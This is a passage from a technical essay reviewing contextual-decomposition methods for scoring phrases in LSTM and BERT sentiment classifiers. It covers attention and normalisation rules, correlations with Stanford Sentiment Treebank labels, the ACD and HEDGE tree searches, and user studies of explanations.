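In an LSTM, CD lets the phrase keep the content that passes through the bias's share of a gate. Equal attention weights are the transformer equivalent of that share, because an attention head produces them when it has no information to act on. The value-only rule is closer to the generalised CD of Jumelet and colleagues, which counts context gates towards the phrase.

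The default makes much less sense in attention, however. An LSTM learns its biases, so the bias share of a gate reflects something about the network, whereas equal weights reflect only the number of positions. With 40 positions, each gets a weight of 1/40, so a one-word phrase with a value of 2 would get a score of 0.05 even if the head had given it a weight of 0.9. In a text of four positions, the same phrase would get ten times as much. In a GPT-like model, the result also depends on the query's position, since the head averages over one position at the start of the text and over more positions later.

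Deeper layers may not correct this. After the first layer, some of the phrase part has reached the other positions, so their queries and keys also contain a phrase part. But $a^\beta$ multiplies two of these parts. If each is a tenth of the full vector and points in the same direction, their product is a hundredth of the product of the full vectors, and the weights stay close to equal. A short phrase in a long review is therefore likely to lose much of its score for reasons unrelated to what BERT attended to.

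The softmax causes a further difficulty. Adding the same number to every $a_i$ leaves the weights and the network's output unchanged, but it can change the phrase's score under the full rule. Suppose the query now comes from the phrase word itself. Raw comparisons of 2.2 for the phrase and 0 for the other word give weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and so do comparisons of 0 and −2.2. The network's output is 1.9 in both cases. Under the full rule, $a^\beta$ keeps only the phrase's comparison with itself and sets the other to zero. In the first case it contains 2.2 and 0, and the phrase's score is 1.8. In the second it contains two zeros, and the score is 1.0.

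### Where interactions come from

The value-only rule has a serious weakness of its own, though these objections seem to favour it. The weights come from the full text and stay the same whichever phrase the analyst picks, so each value is multiplied by a fixed number. At the head's output, the phrase part of "not good" is therefore the sum of the phrase parts of "not" and "good", apart from bias shares, and the interaction score is zero.

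The two-word example shows what is lost. Suppose "good" has the value 2, "not" has the value 1, and the query comes from "not". The raw comparisons are 2.2 for "good" and 0 for "not".

| | "good" | "not" | "not good" | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-only rule | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Full rule | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

With equal weights the output would be 1.5, but the match between the query of "not" and the key of "good" raises it to 1.9. This increase of 0.4 depends on both words, so it makes sense to count it as an interaction.

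BERT's scores can still contain interactions under the value-only rule, because the feed-forward layers after attention are nonlinear. Once attention has brought information about "not" and "good" to the same position, those layers can combine it in ways that a sum of word scores does not reproduce. But the interaction score omits any effect of one word on another's attention weight. Someone using these scores to study negation in BERT could therefore conclude that the model handles it mostly in the feed-forward layers, when the rule had simply excluded interactions through attention weights.

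The value-only rule seems the better choice for scoring phrases in a long review, since its scores at least depend on where the model attended. The full rule is more suitable for measuring interactions, though its scores depend on the length of the text and on raw comparisons that the softmax ignores.

### Removing the phrase instead

Methods that don't split activations also have to do something with the attention weights. Take the example again with the query outside the phrase, and with raw comparisons of 2.2 for the phrase and 0 for the other word. The phrase's effect on the output of 1.9 comes out as follows:

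| Method | What happens to the weights | Effect of the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Value-only rule | They stay at 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.8 |
| Full rule | Both become 0.5 for the phrase's share | 1.0 |
| Hide the phrase's position from the head | The other word gets a weight of 1 | 0.9 |
| Replace the phrase's vector with zeros | Both become 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Gradient times input | They respond to a small change in the phrase | 2.0 |

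Hiding the position lowers the output by 0.9, to 1. Replacing it with a zero vector lowers the output to 0.5, because the zero vector has a value of 0 but still takes half the attention weight. Gradient times input assigns the phrase 1.8 for its content and another 0.2 for its effect on the attention weights.

These numbers are all calculated correctly, but they differ because the methods treat attention differently. A phrase that attracts attention draws weight away from other words, and a method can return that weight, keep it where it was or share it out equally. The shift in weight also affects the simpler alternative of giving the classifier only the phrase. Jin and colleagues did this in BERT by masking every word except the phrase and the special marker whose final vector determines the logits. The marker can then divide its attention only between itself and the phrase, so the phrase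 usually gets much more weight than it has in a full review. This unusual input may be one reason why the approach worked less well on BERT than on an LSTM.

### Layer normalisation and GELU

In each layer, BERT adds the output of attention to its input, normalises the result, passes it through a small feed-forward network, and then adds and normalises again. Addition needs no special rule. Layer normalisation rescales the entries of a vector $z$ to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then applies a learned multiplier $w$ and bias $b$:

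$$\text{LN}(z) = \frac{z - m(z)}{s(z)} \odot w + b$$

The mean $m(z)$ splits exactly into the phrase part and the rest, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, but the standard deviation $s(z)$ doesn't, because it depends on both parts together.

The phrase-alone rule would fail badly for layer normalisation, which returns the same result for a vector and for a thousand times that vector. A phrase that had contributed almost nothing would be scaled to the same size as one that had contributed nearly everything.

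Jin and colleagues got better results by dividing both parts by the full divisor when a phrase was shorter than a set threshold. Suppose an entry is 4 after subtracting the mean, 3 of it comes from the phrase, and the divisor is 2. The phrase part becomes 1.5 and the rest 0.5. This method assumes that a short phrase has a negligible effect on the divisor, which is plausible for one word among forty but hard to verify for a word that strongly affects the prediction. The threshold also means that short and long phrases are scored by different rules. If two clauses are shorter than the threshold but the sentence they form is longer, some of the interaction between them may come from the change of rule.

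GELU, the activation function in BERT's feed-forward layers, is similar to ReLU but smooth. It multiplies a number $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than $x$. Both of the older rules can be applied to it because GELU(0) is 0, but they give different results. For a phrase term of 1 and a rest term of −2, the output is −0.16, of which the averaging rule assigns 0.36 to the phrase and the phrase-alone rule assigns 0.84. Under SCD's rule, a sampled context with the same rest term gives the phrase −0.11.

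Hsu and colleagues give no rule for layer normalisation or GELU. They write that once the linear maps have a rule, self-attention is the only module left to account for, and they refer readers to the papers on LSTMs and image networks for other formulas. Neither of those papers covers layer normalisation. The published equations are therefore not enough to calculate a BERT phrase score, and two programs that both follow them could give different scores.

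### A decomposition with "no approximations"

The revised paper says that CD-T uses "mathematical decomposition equations with no approximations". This contrasts it with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing some of a network's activations. The claim is correct in the sense that CD-T does not need this estimate and its two parts add up exactly to the network's own activations.

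As with the LSTM, an exact sum is little evidence that the phrase part is right, because different splits can give the same total. In the worked step, 1.8 and 0.1 add up to 1.9, and so do 1.0 and 0.9.

Hsu and colleagues describe the general principle of CD as writing a layer's output as a formula in $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and giving the phrase every term that contains only $\beta$. This rule determines how to split a product of sums. It doesn't determine how to split a softmax, because a ratio of exponentials doesn't separate into a term for the phrase and a term for the rest. Applying the softmax to the phrase's comparisons alone is a further convention, and it produces the equal weights.

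Two other steps are also conventions. The paper justifies the bias rule as keeping the bias from changing the relative sizes of the two parts. This works when both parts have the same sign, but if they are 3 and −1 and the bias is 1, they become 3.75 and −0.75, and the ratio of their sizes rises from 3 to 5. An appendix adds an adjustment for parts with opposite signs, which sets one part to zero and gives the other the whole activation to preserve the sum. In the LSTM example with parts of 0.58 and −0.42, the phrase would then get either 0.16 or 0. The adjustment prevents large parts from cancelling each other, which is the likely cause of the extreme values in image networks. However, a tiny change in the input could move the entire activation from one part to the other.

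### Finding circuits

The revised paper uses CD-T mainly to find circuits, the attention heads that carry out a particular task. The first part of the decomposition is now usually the difference between a head's output and its average over a set of texts, and the second is that average. The two parts no longer stand for a phrase and its context. CD-T calculates how strongly the first part affects later heads and the logits, and a search removes the heads that matter least.

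Hsu and colleagues tested this on three tasks whose circuits other researchers had already found by hand: naming the recipient in a sentence with two people, completing a range of years with a later year, and predicting an argument name in the documentation of a Python function. CD-T's average ROC AUC was 97%, meaning that it ranked a random head from the hand-found circuit above a random head from outside it 97% of the time. CD-T took seconds, while ACDC, an older automatic method, often took hours. EAP was about as fast as CD-T but ranked the heads slightly less well on two of the tasks. CD-T's circuits also needed fewer components than ACDC's or EAP's to match the full models' performance.

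The paper warns that the right starting split can be subtle and may depend on the task. The 2024 version lists further limits: the experiments cover few models and datasets, and the circuits consist only of attention heads.

These results support using CD-T to rank heads quickly. They give weaker support for its phrase scores, because a ranking can be right even when the scores behind it are wrong, and none of the three tasks involves dividing a prediction among the phrases of a text. The circuits found by hand in earlier experiments may also be incomplete.

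## How closely do phrase scores match human sentiment labels?

The 2018 experiments with human labels covered only negations and phrases that go against the rest of the review. Jin and colleagues ran a broader test a year later. They used CD and seven other methods to score the phrases in SST's parse trees for an LSTM and BERT, then correlated the scores with the human labels. CD had the lowest correlation of the eight methods on BERT, and only ACD did worse on the LSTM.

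### Every phrase in the parse tree

The LSTM, which has one layer and a 128-dimensional hidden state, classified 82% of reviews correctly, and BERT classified 92% correctly. Neither network was trained on SST's phrase labels, so the main doubt about the 2018 results doesn't apply to this test.

The phrase correlation is the Pearson correlation between a method's scores and the human ratings across phrases from many sentences. A binary parse tree over 20 words has 39 nodes, 20 of which are single words. If every node counts, as in SST's own list of phrases, single words make up more than half of the comparisons, and a good method must also give words such as "the" a score near zero. The word correlation uses the coefficients of a linear model, as it did in 2018.

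| Method | BERT, phrases | LSTM, phrases | BERT, words | LSTM, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.663 | 0.565 | 0.627 | 0.723 |
| SCD | 0.602 | 0.566 | 0.548 | 0.715 |
| GradSHAP | 0.599 | 0.540 | 0.507 | 0.702 |
| Phrase fed in alone | 0.489 | 0.559 | 0.201 | 0.680 |
| Training-set average | 0.474 | 0.496 | 0.522 | 0.727 |
| Occlusion | 0.408 | 0.490 | 0.223 | 0.649 |
| ACD | 0.370 | 0.186 | 0.305 | 0.250 |
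| CD | 0.307 | 0.473 | 0.233 | 0.623 |

GradSHAP combines integrated gradients with Shapley values and scores a phrase by adding up the scores of its words. The training-set average measures a phrase's mean effect over the training reviews that contain it. This average works well for single words, but many longer phrases never occur in training, and for those it does little better than occlusion.

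Based on the squared correlations, a linear fit to SOC's scores on BERT accounts for 44% of the variation in the human labels, compared with 9% for CD's scores. The range is narrower on the LSTM, from 22% for CD to 32% for SCD.

SOC, SCD, GradSHAP and ACD have higher correlations on BERT than on the LSTM, as one would expect, because a more accurate classifier should classify phrases more as people do. CD's correlation falls from 0.473 to 0.307, which suggests that the problem is how CD works on BERT, not how BERT classifies the phrases. The result applies to only one adaptation of CD to BERT, and another rule for attention might do better.

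### Why did CD do so well in 2018?

The choice of cases partly explains why occlusion loses by much less over a whole parse tree than in the 2018 tests. Those tests used phrases that contradict their surroundings, where mixing in the surrounding sentiment does the most harm, but over a whole tree such mixing often helps.

The two statistics also measure different things. The 2018 test measured only how well a cut-off separates positive from negative phrases, whereas a Pearson correlation also depends on the size of the scores. Suppose two negative phrases with the label −1 both score −1, and two positive phrases with the label 1 score 1 and 10. The groups separate perfectly, so the 2018 statistic is 1, but the correlation is only 0.71 because of the score of 10. CD's two parts can both grow large while cancelling each other, and a few extreme phrase scores produced this way would lower its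 correlation without affecting how well it separates the groups. It is not known whether this happened on BERT.

These differences can't explain everything, because both papers used nominally the same word test and still ranked the methods differently. On SST, Murdoch and colleagues reported 0.758 for CD and 0.510 for occlusion, while Jin and colleagues reported 0.623 for CD and 0.649 for occlusion. INK Lab's version of CD treats the current word and the biases differently from the 2018 paper's version, which may have lowered CD's score but can't have raised occlusion's by 0.14. The LSTMs, the linear models or the occlusion programs must have differed too.

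Training on phrase labels is one possible explanation. The 2018 LSTM probably learned from them, and it was about five percentage points more accurate than the later one. In *Sentiment analysis is not solved!*, Barnes and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the five-class version of SST. Its accuracy was 53.0% when trained on 8,544 labelled sentences and 55.1% when trained on 155,019 labelled phrases. On a separate collection of difficult sentences, the phrase-trained model did much better on negation and on words that strengthen or weaken a sentiment, but worse on irony. One of the 2018 experiments also examined negation, so a network trained on phrase labels would have learned more of what CD was trying to detect.

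CD doesn't always perform poorly, either. On the Yelp LSTM, its word correlation was 0.745, above occlusion (0.694) and slightly above GradSHAP (0.739). Yelp has no phrase labels, so phrase correlation can't be measured there.

CD's lead in 2018 seems to have been real for the networks and phrases in that paper, but it doesn't seem to extend to phrases in general. The lead also disappeared when another group trained another LSTM of similar size, so it is a poor basis for choosing a method.

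### The phrase on its own

Feeding the LSTM only the phrase, the baseline that the 2018 paper lacked, gives a phrase correlation of 0.559. This is within 0.007 of SCD and SOC and well above CD's 0.473. Jin and colleagues report no margins of error, and another training run could easily reverse a gap of 0.007.

For the LSTM, neither the decomposition nor the sampling helps much in reproducing human phrase labels. The baseline, which feeds in the phrase alone, takes one run on a short text, while SOC takes 40 runs on a long one. The baseline also has an advantage in this test because the LSTM is given only the phrase, as SST's raters were.

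The case for the more elaborate methods is that they still work when the network gives strange outputs for fragments. To make the baseline fail, Jin and colleagues trained an LSTM with reversed labels for single words. On this network, the baseline's phrase correlation was only 0.09, while SCD and SOC both stayed above 0.55. A network with ordinary training may never behave like that, but a user can't tell from its accuracy on full reviews whether it does.

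On BERT, the baseline gets 0.489 for phrases but only 0.201 for words, so BERT's output for a lone word is a poor guide to the word's usual effect. This may depend on how the phrase is isolated. The researchers masked the other words instead of removing them, so the phrase presumably kept its original position numbers. Entering the phrase as a text of its own gives BERT a different and more familiar input, and the results could differ.

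### Labels that ignore the sentence

SST labels each distinct phrase once, so "favorite" has the same label in "my favorite film" and in "used to be my favorite". If a method gives the word different scores in the two contexts, they can't both match the label, even if both correctly describe what the network did. The test therefore favours context-independent scores, which SCD and SOC aim to produce but occlusion does not.

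In an appendix, Jin and colleagues repeat the test after averaging the scores of each word and phrase over the 2,210 test sentences. Averaging removes much of the variation between contexts, so a method that lags mainly because of that variation should catch up.

| Method, on BERT | Words | Words, averaged | Phrases | Phrases, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 0.627 | 0.628 | 0.663 | 0.671 |
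| SCD | 0.548 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.607 |
| GradSHAP | 0.507 | 0.544 | 0.599 | 0.608 |
| Occlusion | 0.223 | 0.295 | 0.408 | 0.437 |
| CD | 0.233 | 0.364 | 0.307 | 0.376 |

Averaging a phrase's scores across its occurrences helps CD the most, and for words it moves CD clearly ahead of occlusion. So CD's scores do shift from sentence to sentence, as the argument about the averaging rule predicts, and this lowers their agreement with the labels. Words are the better test because most long phrases occur only once, which leaves nothing to average. Even for words, averaging closes only about two fifths of the original gap to SCD, so CD remains far behind. The rest of the gap must come from something other than ordinary variation between contexts, perhaps from how the two methods handle BERT's other layers.

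GradSHAP's result is more awkward for the whole line of work, which began with the objection to adding up word scores. GradSHAP adds up word scores and makes no attempt at context independence, yet on BERT it ties with SCD, at 0.599 against 0.602, and after averaging it is ahead by 0.001. Since a purely additive method does this well, the test reveals little about whether the other methods capture interactions.

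The researchers show one sentence where the difference is visible. BERT classified it as negative, and its sentiment changes at the word "but". The maps of SCD and SOC show this change, while those of CD and GradSHAP don't. This is a single example that the researchers picked, but it suggests that a method can miss such a change and still have almost the same correlation over a treebank of mostly simpler phrases.

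Noise in the labels has a limited effect on the results. Each label averages three ratings whose variance was 9.7 on average, so its error variance is about 3.2. If the labels had a total variance of 16 on the same 25-point scale (an assumed figure), scores that matched the true sentiment perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.89 with the labels. That is well above every number in the table, and the noise is the same for all methods, so it shouldn't change their order much.

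### Blanks in place of the context

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, repeated the comparison on another BERT classifier with a method of their own, ArchAttribute. To score a phrase, they replace every other word with the token "_" and subtract the logit of a text made only of such blanks. With $x$ for the text, $x'$ for the all-blank text and $p$ for the phrase, the score is

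$$\phi(p) = f(x_p;\, x'_{\setminus p}) - f(x')$$

where $f$ is the logit and the first term keeps only the phrase from the original. For "very bad" in "not very bad", this is the logit of "_ very bad" minus the logit of "_ _ _". The other words of the sentence can't influence the score, apart from their number and the position they leave for the phrase. The method is thus a close relative of feeding in the phrase alone.

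| Method | Phrase correlation, highest and lowest 10% of scores |
|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | 0.836 |
| SOC | 0.794 |
| SCD | 0.742 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.737 |
| Occlusion with "_" | 0.639 |

These correlations are much higher than the earlier ones, but they cover only the phrases to which each method gives its most extreme scores, and that selection alone raises a correlation. If scores and labels followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.60 over all phrases, the correlation among phrases with scores in the top or bottom tenth would be 0.80. The 0.836 is therefore not evidence that ArchAttribute matches human labels more closely than SOC did in the earlier test. Each method is also tested on a different set of phrases, though Tsang and colleagues report similar results at other cut-offs.

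The ranking of the methods is more informative than the numbers. SOC again beats SCD, and both beat occlusion. Integrated gradients, which adds up word scores, again ties with SCD. Tsang and colleagues also excluded whole-sentence labels from the comparison, so the tie isn't due to methods getting credit for the classifier's own prediction. They did not test plain CD.

ArchAttribute's success seems at odds with two findings of Jin and colleagues, who got poor results on BERT when they isolated the phrase and who found that sampled contexts worked better than padding. The difference may come from how the surrounding words were blanked out. BERT can attend to the token "_" as ordinary text, but when positions are hidden, it can attend only to the phrase and the special marker. If this is the reason, the simple baseline failed on BERT partly because of how it was implemented. But the two groups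 used different classifiers and selected phrases differently, and neither paper directly compared the two kinds of blank.

Both comparisons used networks that are small by current standards, and both classifiers output a sentiment label directly. To score phrases for a chatbot that states its verdict in words, researchers would first have to choose a suitable logit to explain, so the rankings can't be assumed to hold for chatbots.

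### The phrases that CD-T ranks highest

The first version of the CD-T paper, *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers* (Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2024), lists the phrases from SST's validation set that score highest for each class, five for each of six phrase lengths. It does not report a correlation between the scores and the phrase labels, so the tables above omit CD-T.

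| Length in tokens | Among the most positive | Among the most negative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "power", "fun", "giggle" | "not", "awful", "lacks" |
| 3 | "a beautiful madness", "fun to watch" | "the movie fails", "'s not the" |
| 5 | "doesn't waste", "it's worth checking" | "a real downer?", "feels too formulaic and" |
| 8 | "binoche makes it interesting trying to find" | "doesn't offer much besides" |
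| 12 | "mr. tsai is a very original artist in his medium" | "good performances, but the movie doesn't quite fly" |

Hsu and colleagues say that all the listed phrases have the right sentiment. Most do, but "'s not the" and "not the ultimate" hardly express an opinion when read alone.

CD-T ranks "doesn't waste" among the most positive phrases of its length, even though "not" is among the most negative single words and "waste" is presumably negative too. The phrase's score therefore isn't a sum of typical word scores, which would be negative. This version of CD-T doesn't split the attention weights, so the reversal probably comes from BERT's feed-forward layers or from information about the negation that had already reached the vector for "waste".

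The list is a weak test of the scores in general because it shows only the extremes, where even a poor method is usually right. If scores and labels follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.3, close to plain CD's on BERT, a phrase that scores three standard deviations above the mean would have an above-average label about five times in six. The long phrases are an even easier test. Fifteen words often make up most of a review, so a score that only reflected BERT's prediction for the whole review would also put favourable passages at the top.

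The researchers also could not have checked many of these phrases against SST, which labels only phrases in the parse tree. Fragments such as "is brilliant as" and "into something strangely" are not phrases in the tree, so the researchers relied on their own judgement that they are "indeed" positive or negative. The classifier came from TextAttack, a public collection of models, and may well have been trained on labelled phrases, since a common training file for SST contains them. Correlating phrase scores with SST labels for a BERT trained only on sentences would be much more informative, and it would take little extra work because the labels are public.

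### Phrases that don't follow from their words

Additive methods do well on SST because most of its phrases are easy. Dankers and Lucas found that the sentiment of most phrases they tested was predictable from the phrases' two halves, and SST also contains many simpler phrases, such as a noun with an article. An average over all SST phrases therefore mostly measures whether a method can find the sentiment words.

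Phrases that contain both positive and negative words are one recognisable group of difficult cases. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) studied two- and three-word phrases of this kind in *Sentiment Composition of Words with Opposing Polarities*. For most of them, the polarity and part of speech of each word were not enough to predict the phrase's sentiment reliably. No simple rule, such as using the adjective's polarity, worked for all of them. A trained system that also used each word's sentiment strength and word vector got more than 80% right, so the information is partly in the words, but adding up their polarities is not enough to recover it.

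Idioms are even harder to score. In *Confirming the Non-compositionality of Idioms for Sentiment Analysis*, Hwang and Hidey (2019) computed a sentiment score for each idiom from its component words and found no discernible relation between these scores and crowdworkers' labels.

A separate correlation for mixed phrases would test the claim behind CD much better than a single number for the whole treebank. If SCD and SOC capture interactions, they should clearly outperform GradSHAP on these phrases. CD was designed for such cases and did well on them in the 2018 tests, so the same breakdown could also show whether it has an advantage there despite its poor average on BERT.

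Interaction scores need yet another test, because a correct interaction score can have the opposite sign to the phrase's label. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) applied an interaction method called Integrated Hessians to SST sentences in *Explaining Explanations* and found a negative interaction in "a good". Two negative words can also have a positive interaction while their phrase still scores negative, as in the earlier example of "not bad".

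Integrated Hessians' phrase correlation of only 0.128 in the comparison by Tsang and colleagues means little, because the method scores interactions and the labels rate whole phrases. Tsang and colleagues regard such scores as hard to interpret, which is a reasonable objection to using them as phrase scores. The human counterpart of an interaction score would be the label of the phrase minus the labels of its parts, with neutral set to zero. If people rate "not" at −0.1, "bad" at −0.6 and "not bad" at 0.2, the human interaction is 0.9, and CD's interaction score for the same phrase should be positive too. SST has the labels for this calculation wherever a phrase and both its halves appear in the tree. The comparison would still be rough, since the rating scale is bounded and the logit isn't, but it would measure interaction, which additive methods can't provide.

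## Do phrase scores help people judge a model?

A 20-word sentence contains 210 unbroken phrases, more than most people would want to read. A parse tree cuts the number to 39, but most text comes without one, and a grammatical phrase may not have affected the network's prediction. Singh and colleagues therefore used the scores to choose which phrases to show. Their method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), combines their layer rules with a search that builds a tree of phrases from single words upwards. They also tested whether the resulting pictures helped people judge a model, as three later groups did with their own methods.

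### Building a tree from the words up

The search keeps a queue of candidate phrases, each with a priority:

1. CD scores every single word, and the score becomes the word's priority.
2. The search takes the candidate with the highest priority, along with any others close to it, and adds them to the tree.
3. It extends each phrase it has just taken by one neighbouring word, on the left and on the right, and puts the longer phrases in the queue.
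4. The priority of a longer phrase is its CD score minus the score of the phrase it grew from.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the tree covers every word.

The display has the single words in its bottom row and longer phrases above them, up to the full sentence. Colours show the scores.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the method with "not very good". "Very" first joins "good" to make a strongly positive phrase, and "not" then turns it negative. To see how the search gets there, suppose that CD gives "not" −0.6, "very" 0.3 and "good" 1.5, and that "very good" scores 2.4 and the full phrase −1.8. (The numbers are invented.)

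| Round | Phrase taken | Its score | Its priority | Left in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 1.5 | 1.5 | not (0.6), very (0.3) |
| 2 | very good | 2.4 | 0.9 | not (0.6), very (0.3) |
| 3 | not very good | −1.8 | 4.2 | not (0.6), very (0.3) |

The table ranks priorities by absolute value, though the paper doesn't specify whether to ignore the sign. If the sign counted, the full phrase would have a priority of −4.2 and go to the back of the queue, so the search would tend to reach negations last.

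The paper is also unclear about what counts as close in step 2. The written description selects all groups "within k%" of the highest-scoring one, with k set to 90 for text inputs, while the pseudocode selects a top percentile of the queue. Both readings give the same tree for "not very good" but can give different trees for a longer sentence.

The priority in step 4 differs from the interaction score defined earlier because it doesn't subtract the score of the added word. For "not" and "very good", the interaction score is −1.8 − 2.4 + 0.6 = −3.6, compared with a change of −4.2 when only the score of "very good" is subtracted. The difference matters when two strong words stand side by side. If "great" scores 1.5, "fun" 1.4 and "great fun" 2.9, the words don't interact, yet "great fun" gets a priority of at least 1.4. A phrase can therefore appear in the tree even if its score is just the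 sum of its parts' scores. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, define the interaction score as the combined score minus the scores of "the original groups", which suggests that they meant to subtract both.

The phrases also don't have to be grammatical. One tree in the 2018 paper's supplement contains "classic disney adaptation of", which stops in the middle of a longer phrase.

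The search works with any method that scores groups of words. Jin and colleagues ran it with SCD and SOC and kept phrases that scored above a threshold as classification rules. Their examples from film reviews include "insight and honesty" for the positive class and "neither funny nor provocative" for the negative one. They do not report how accurately these rules classify new reviews.

### Cutting a sentence from the top down

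*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) builds the tree in the opposite direction. Its method, HEDGE, starts with the whole text and splits it where the two sides interact least. At each later step, it compares all possible cuts in the remaining pieces and makes the one with the weakest interaction, until only single words remain.

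HEDGE measures the interaction between two sides with the game-theoretic definition that Jin and colleagues also start from. It takes the probability of the predicted class with both sides visible, subtracts the probabilities with only one side visible, and adds back the probability with neither. It repeats this with different sets of other pieces visible and takes a weighted sum, using only the nearest pieces to limit the number of runs. None of this requires access to the network's internals. HEDGE scores each phrase by feeding it to the classifier alone and subtracting the highest output for any other class from the output for the predicted class.

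HEDGE's published formula picks the cut with the lowest interaction, which isn't always the one closest to zero. Suppose a network calls a review positive although it contains "not good". If the probability of the positive class is 0.1 for "not good", 0.4 for "not", 0.9 for "good" and 0.5 for a blank text, the interaction is 0.1 − 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.7. HEDGE would probably cut between these two words early, although they are the words a reader most needs to see together.

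Chen and colleagues prefer cutting to merging because a bottom-up search starts with many small pieces. They argue that this makes the early interaction scores less accurate and that the errors then accumulate. In their example, "a waste of good performance", the bottom-up search joined "waste" and "good" only in the last step, while the top-down search found "waste of good" at an intermediate step. This comparison is weak evidence about ACD because it covers one example and their bottom-up version used HEDGE's interaction score instead of CD's.

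*PE* (2024), which proposes a faster way to build such trees, criticizes HEDGE for ignoring interactions between words that aren't adjacent. ACD ignores them too, because it only adds neighbouring words. In "not a film I would call good", neither method can show "not" and "good" as a pair without the words between them, even though CD itself can score that pair.

### A review that the LSTM misread

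A tree can help locate a mistake. Singh and colleagues show a negative review that their LSTM classified as positive. ACD identified two longer phrases in the review and gave each the right sign, positive for "a great ensemble cast" and negative for "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary". The score became wrong only where the tree joined the two phrases. The researchers suggest that the LSTM had wrongly learned a positive interaction between them.

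The tree rules out the explanation that the LSTM missed the complaint, but it doesn't establish an interaction between the praise and the complaint. If the praise scored 2.5 and the complaint −1.5, their sum would be positive without any interaction, and the LSTM would have given the praise too much weight. The interaction score would distinguish the two cases, but the paper doesn't report it.

Chen and colleagues use trees to compare two networks on the same review. BERT correctly classified a review containing "not a bad" as positive, and HEDGE's tree grouped those three words as a positive phrase. The LSTM classified the review as negative, and in its tree "bad" counted against the film, with no sign that "not" had changed it. The researchers selected all of these examples, so they show what a tree can reveal but not how often it does.

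### Picking the better of two networks

To test whether explanations help people judge a model, Singh and colleagues recruited eleven graduate students at their own university, all of whom had taken a class in machine learning. The researchers shuffled a quarter of the weights in a copy of their SST network, which lowered the copy's accuracy from 85.8% to 79.8%. The students then had to tell from the explanations which network was more accurate.

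Each question covered two reviews, and each network had classified one of them correctly, so the students couldn't just pick the network with more right answers. The reviews were five to twenty words long. Every student answered 36 questions, three for each of four methods (ACD, CD, integrated gradients and occlusion) on each of three datasets (SST and two image collections).

On SST, the students beat random guessing only with ACD and CD. ACD's lead over integrated gradients and occlusion was statistically significant, but its lead over CD wasn't. The paper shows the success rates only in a bar chart. CD presumably appeared as a row of word scores, like the bottom row of an ACD display, so only the comparison between ACD and CD tests whether the tree helps. The result is therefore better evidence for CD's scores than for showing people phrases.

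One strength of this task is that an explanation has to reflect something about the network to do well. A method that coloured words by their dictionary meaning would make both networks look the same, and the students would have to guess.

For each method, the SST results rest on only 33 answers, from eleven students who each answered three questions. Random guessing would get 22 or more of them right about 4% of the time. All 33 answers also concern the same three sets of reviews, so if one set happened to suit a method, it could raise that method's success rate considerably. Recruiting more students wouldn't fix this.

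The worse network was also artificial. Shuffled weights may produce erratic scores that are easy to spot, but in practice people choose between networks that were both trained normally. These networks might differ in how they treat sarcasm, for example, without either producing obviously erratic scores.

Hsu and colleagues used nearly the same design in the first version of their CD-T paper, again with eleven graduate students who had machine-learning training. Each student made 24 comparisons of BERT models on SST-2, the two-class version of SST, and on AGNews, a collection of news articles on four topics. Weakening the models reduced their accuracy from 92.4% to 60.9% on SST-2 and from 95.1% to 66.7% on AGNews.

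The other methods were integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP. LIME alters the text many times and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs, and SHAP estimates a Shapley value for each word. CD-T did better than LIME and SHAP. It did about as well as integrated gradients on SST-2 but worse on AGNews, so the study gives no reason to prefer it to integrated gradients, which was already seven years old. The main text of the 2025 revision no longer includes the study.

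Telling the networks apart should have been much easier here than in the 2018 study, because their accuracy on film reviews differed by about 31 percentage points instead of 6. With two classes, an accuracy of 60.9% isn't far above chance.

The students never saw a phrase score. The displays coloured single words blue, with darker shades for larger contributions. One review said a boxing film's tricks were "not enough to salvage" it. A student could see how much "not" mattered but couldn't tell whether it made the review more or less favourable. The study therefore gives some evidence that CD-T's word scores are useful, but it can't show whether the method's phrase scores are.

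### Which explanations do people trust?

Studies by Singh, Hsu, Jin and their respective colleagues asked people to rank four explanations of the same prediction by how much each made them trust the model. In Singh's study, students ranked explanations of three predictions per dataset. On SST, they placed ACD above each of the other methods, with p-values below 0.005. In the CD-T study, students made ten rankings, and CD-T ranked above LIME and SHAP.

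ACD's display may have helped it as well as its scores, since a tree shows more than a row of coloured words. Jin and colleagues controlled for this on SST-2 by displaying the scores of SOC, SCD, ACD and GradSHAP for a BERT model in the same parse trees. People ranked SOC significantly higher than ACD (p < 0.05) and GradSHAP (p < 0.001).

A second comparison used relation extraction, the task of finding how two people or organisations in a sentence are related. The network was an LSTM, and ACD's search built the trees. SCD ranked first, significantly ahead of CD and of feeding the network the phrase alone, with p-values below one in a million. Such a small p-value requires a clear preference across many rankings, but the paper doesn't report how many people took part or what they knew about machine learning.

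On SST-2, people may have noticed something about the scores that correlations with human labels don't capture. GradSHAP's scores matched those labels much better than ACD's did on BERT, yet the evidence that people preferred SOC to GradSHAP was stronger than the evidence that they preferred it to ACD. GradSHAP's trees always score a phrase as the sum of its words, which people may have found unconvincing in sentences with a negation or a "but". The p-values alone can't confirm this, since they also depend on how much the rankings varied.

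However, people can trust a model more without judging it better. An explanation is useful if it makes people trust a model more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Singh and colleagues showed participants only correct predictions in this part of their study, and Jin and colleagues did the same for relation extraction. Hsu and colleagues showed only the better of their two models. None of the three studies reports whether an explanation made people more suspicious of a wrong prediction.

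People can also rank an explanation highly for trust when it has nothing to do with the network. If someone coloured the phrases using SST's human labels, the tree would look sensible and people would probably rank it first. Unlike the trust ranking, the task of picking the better network would expose this trick.

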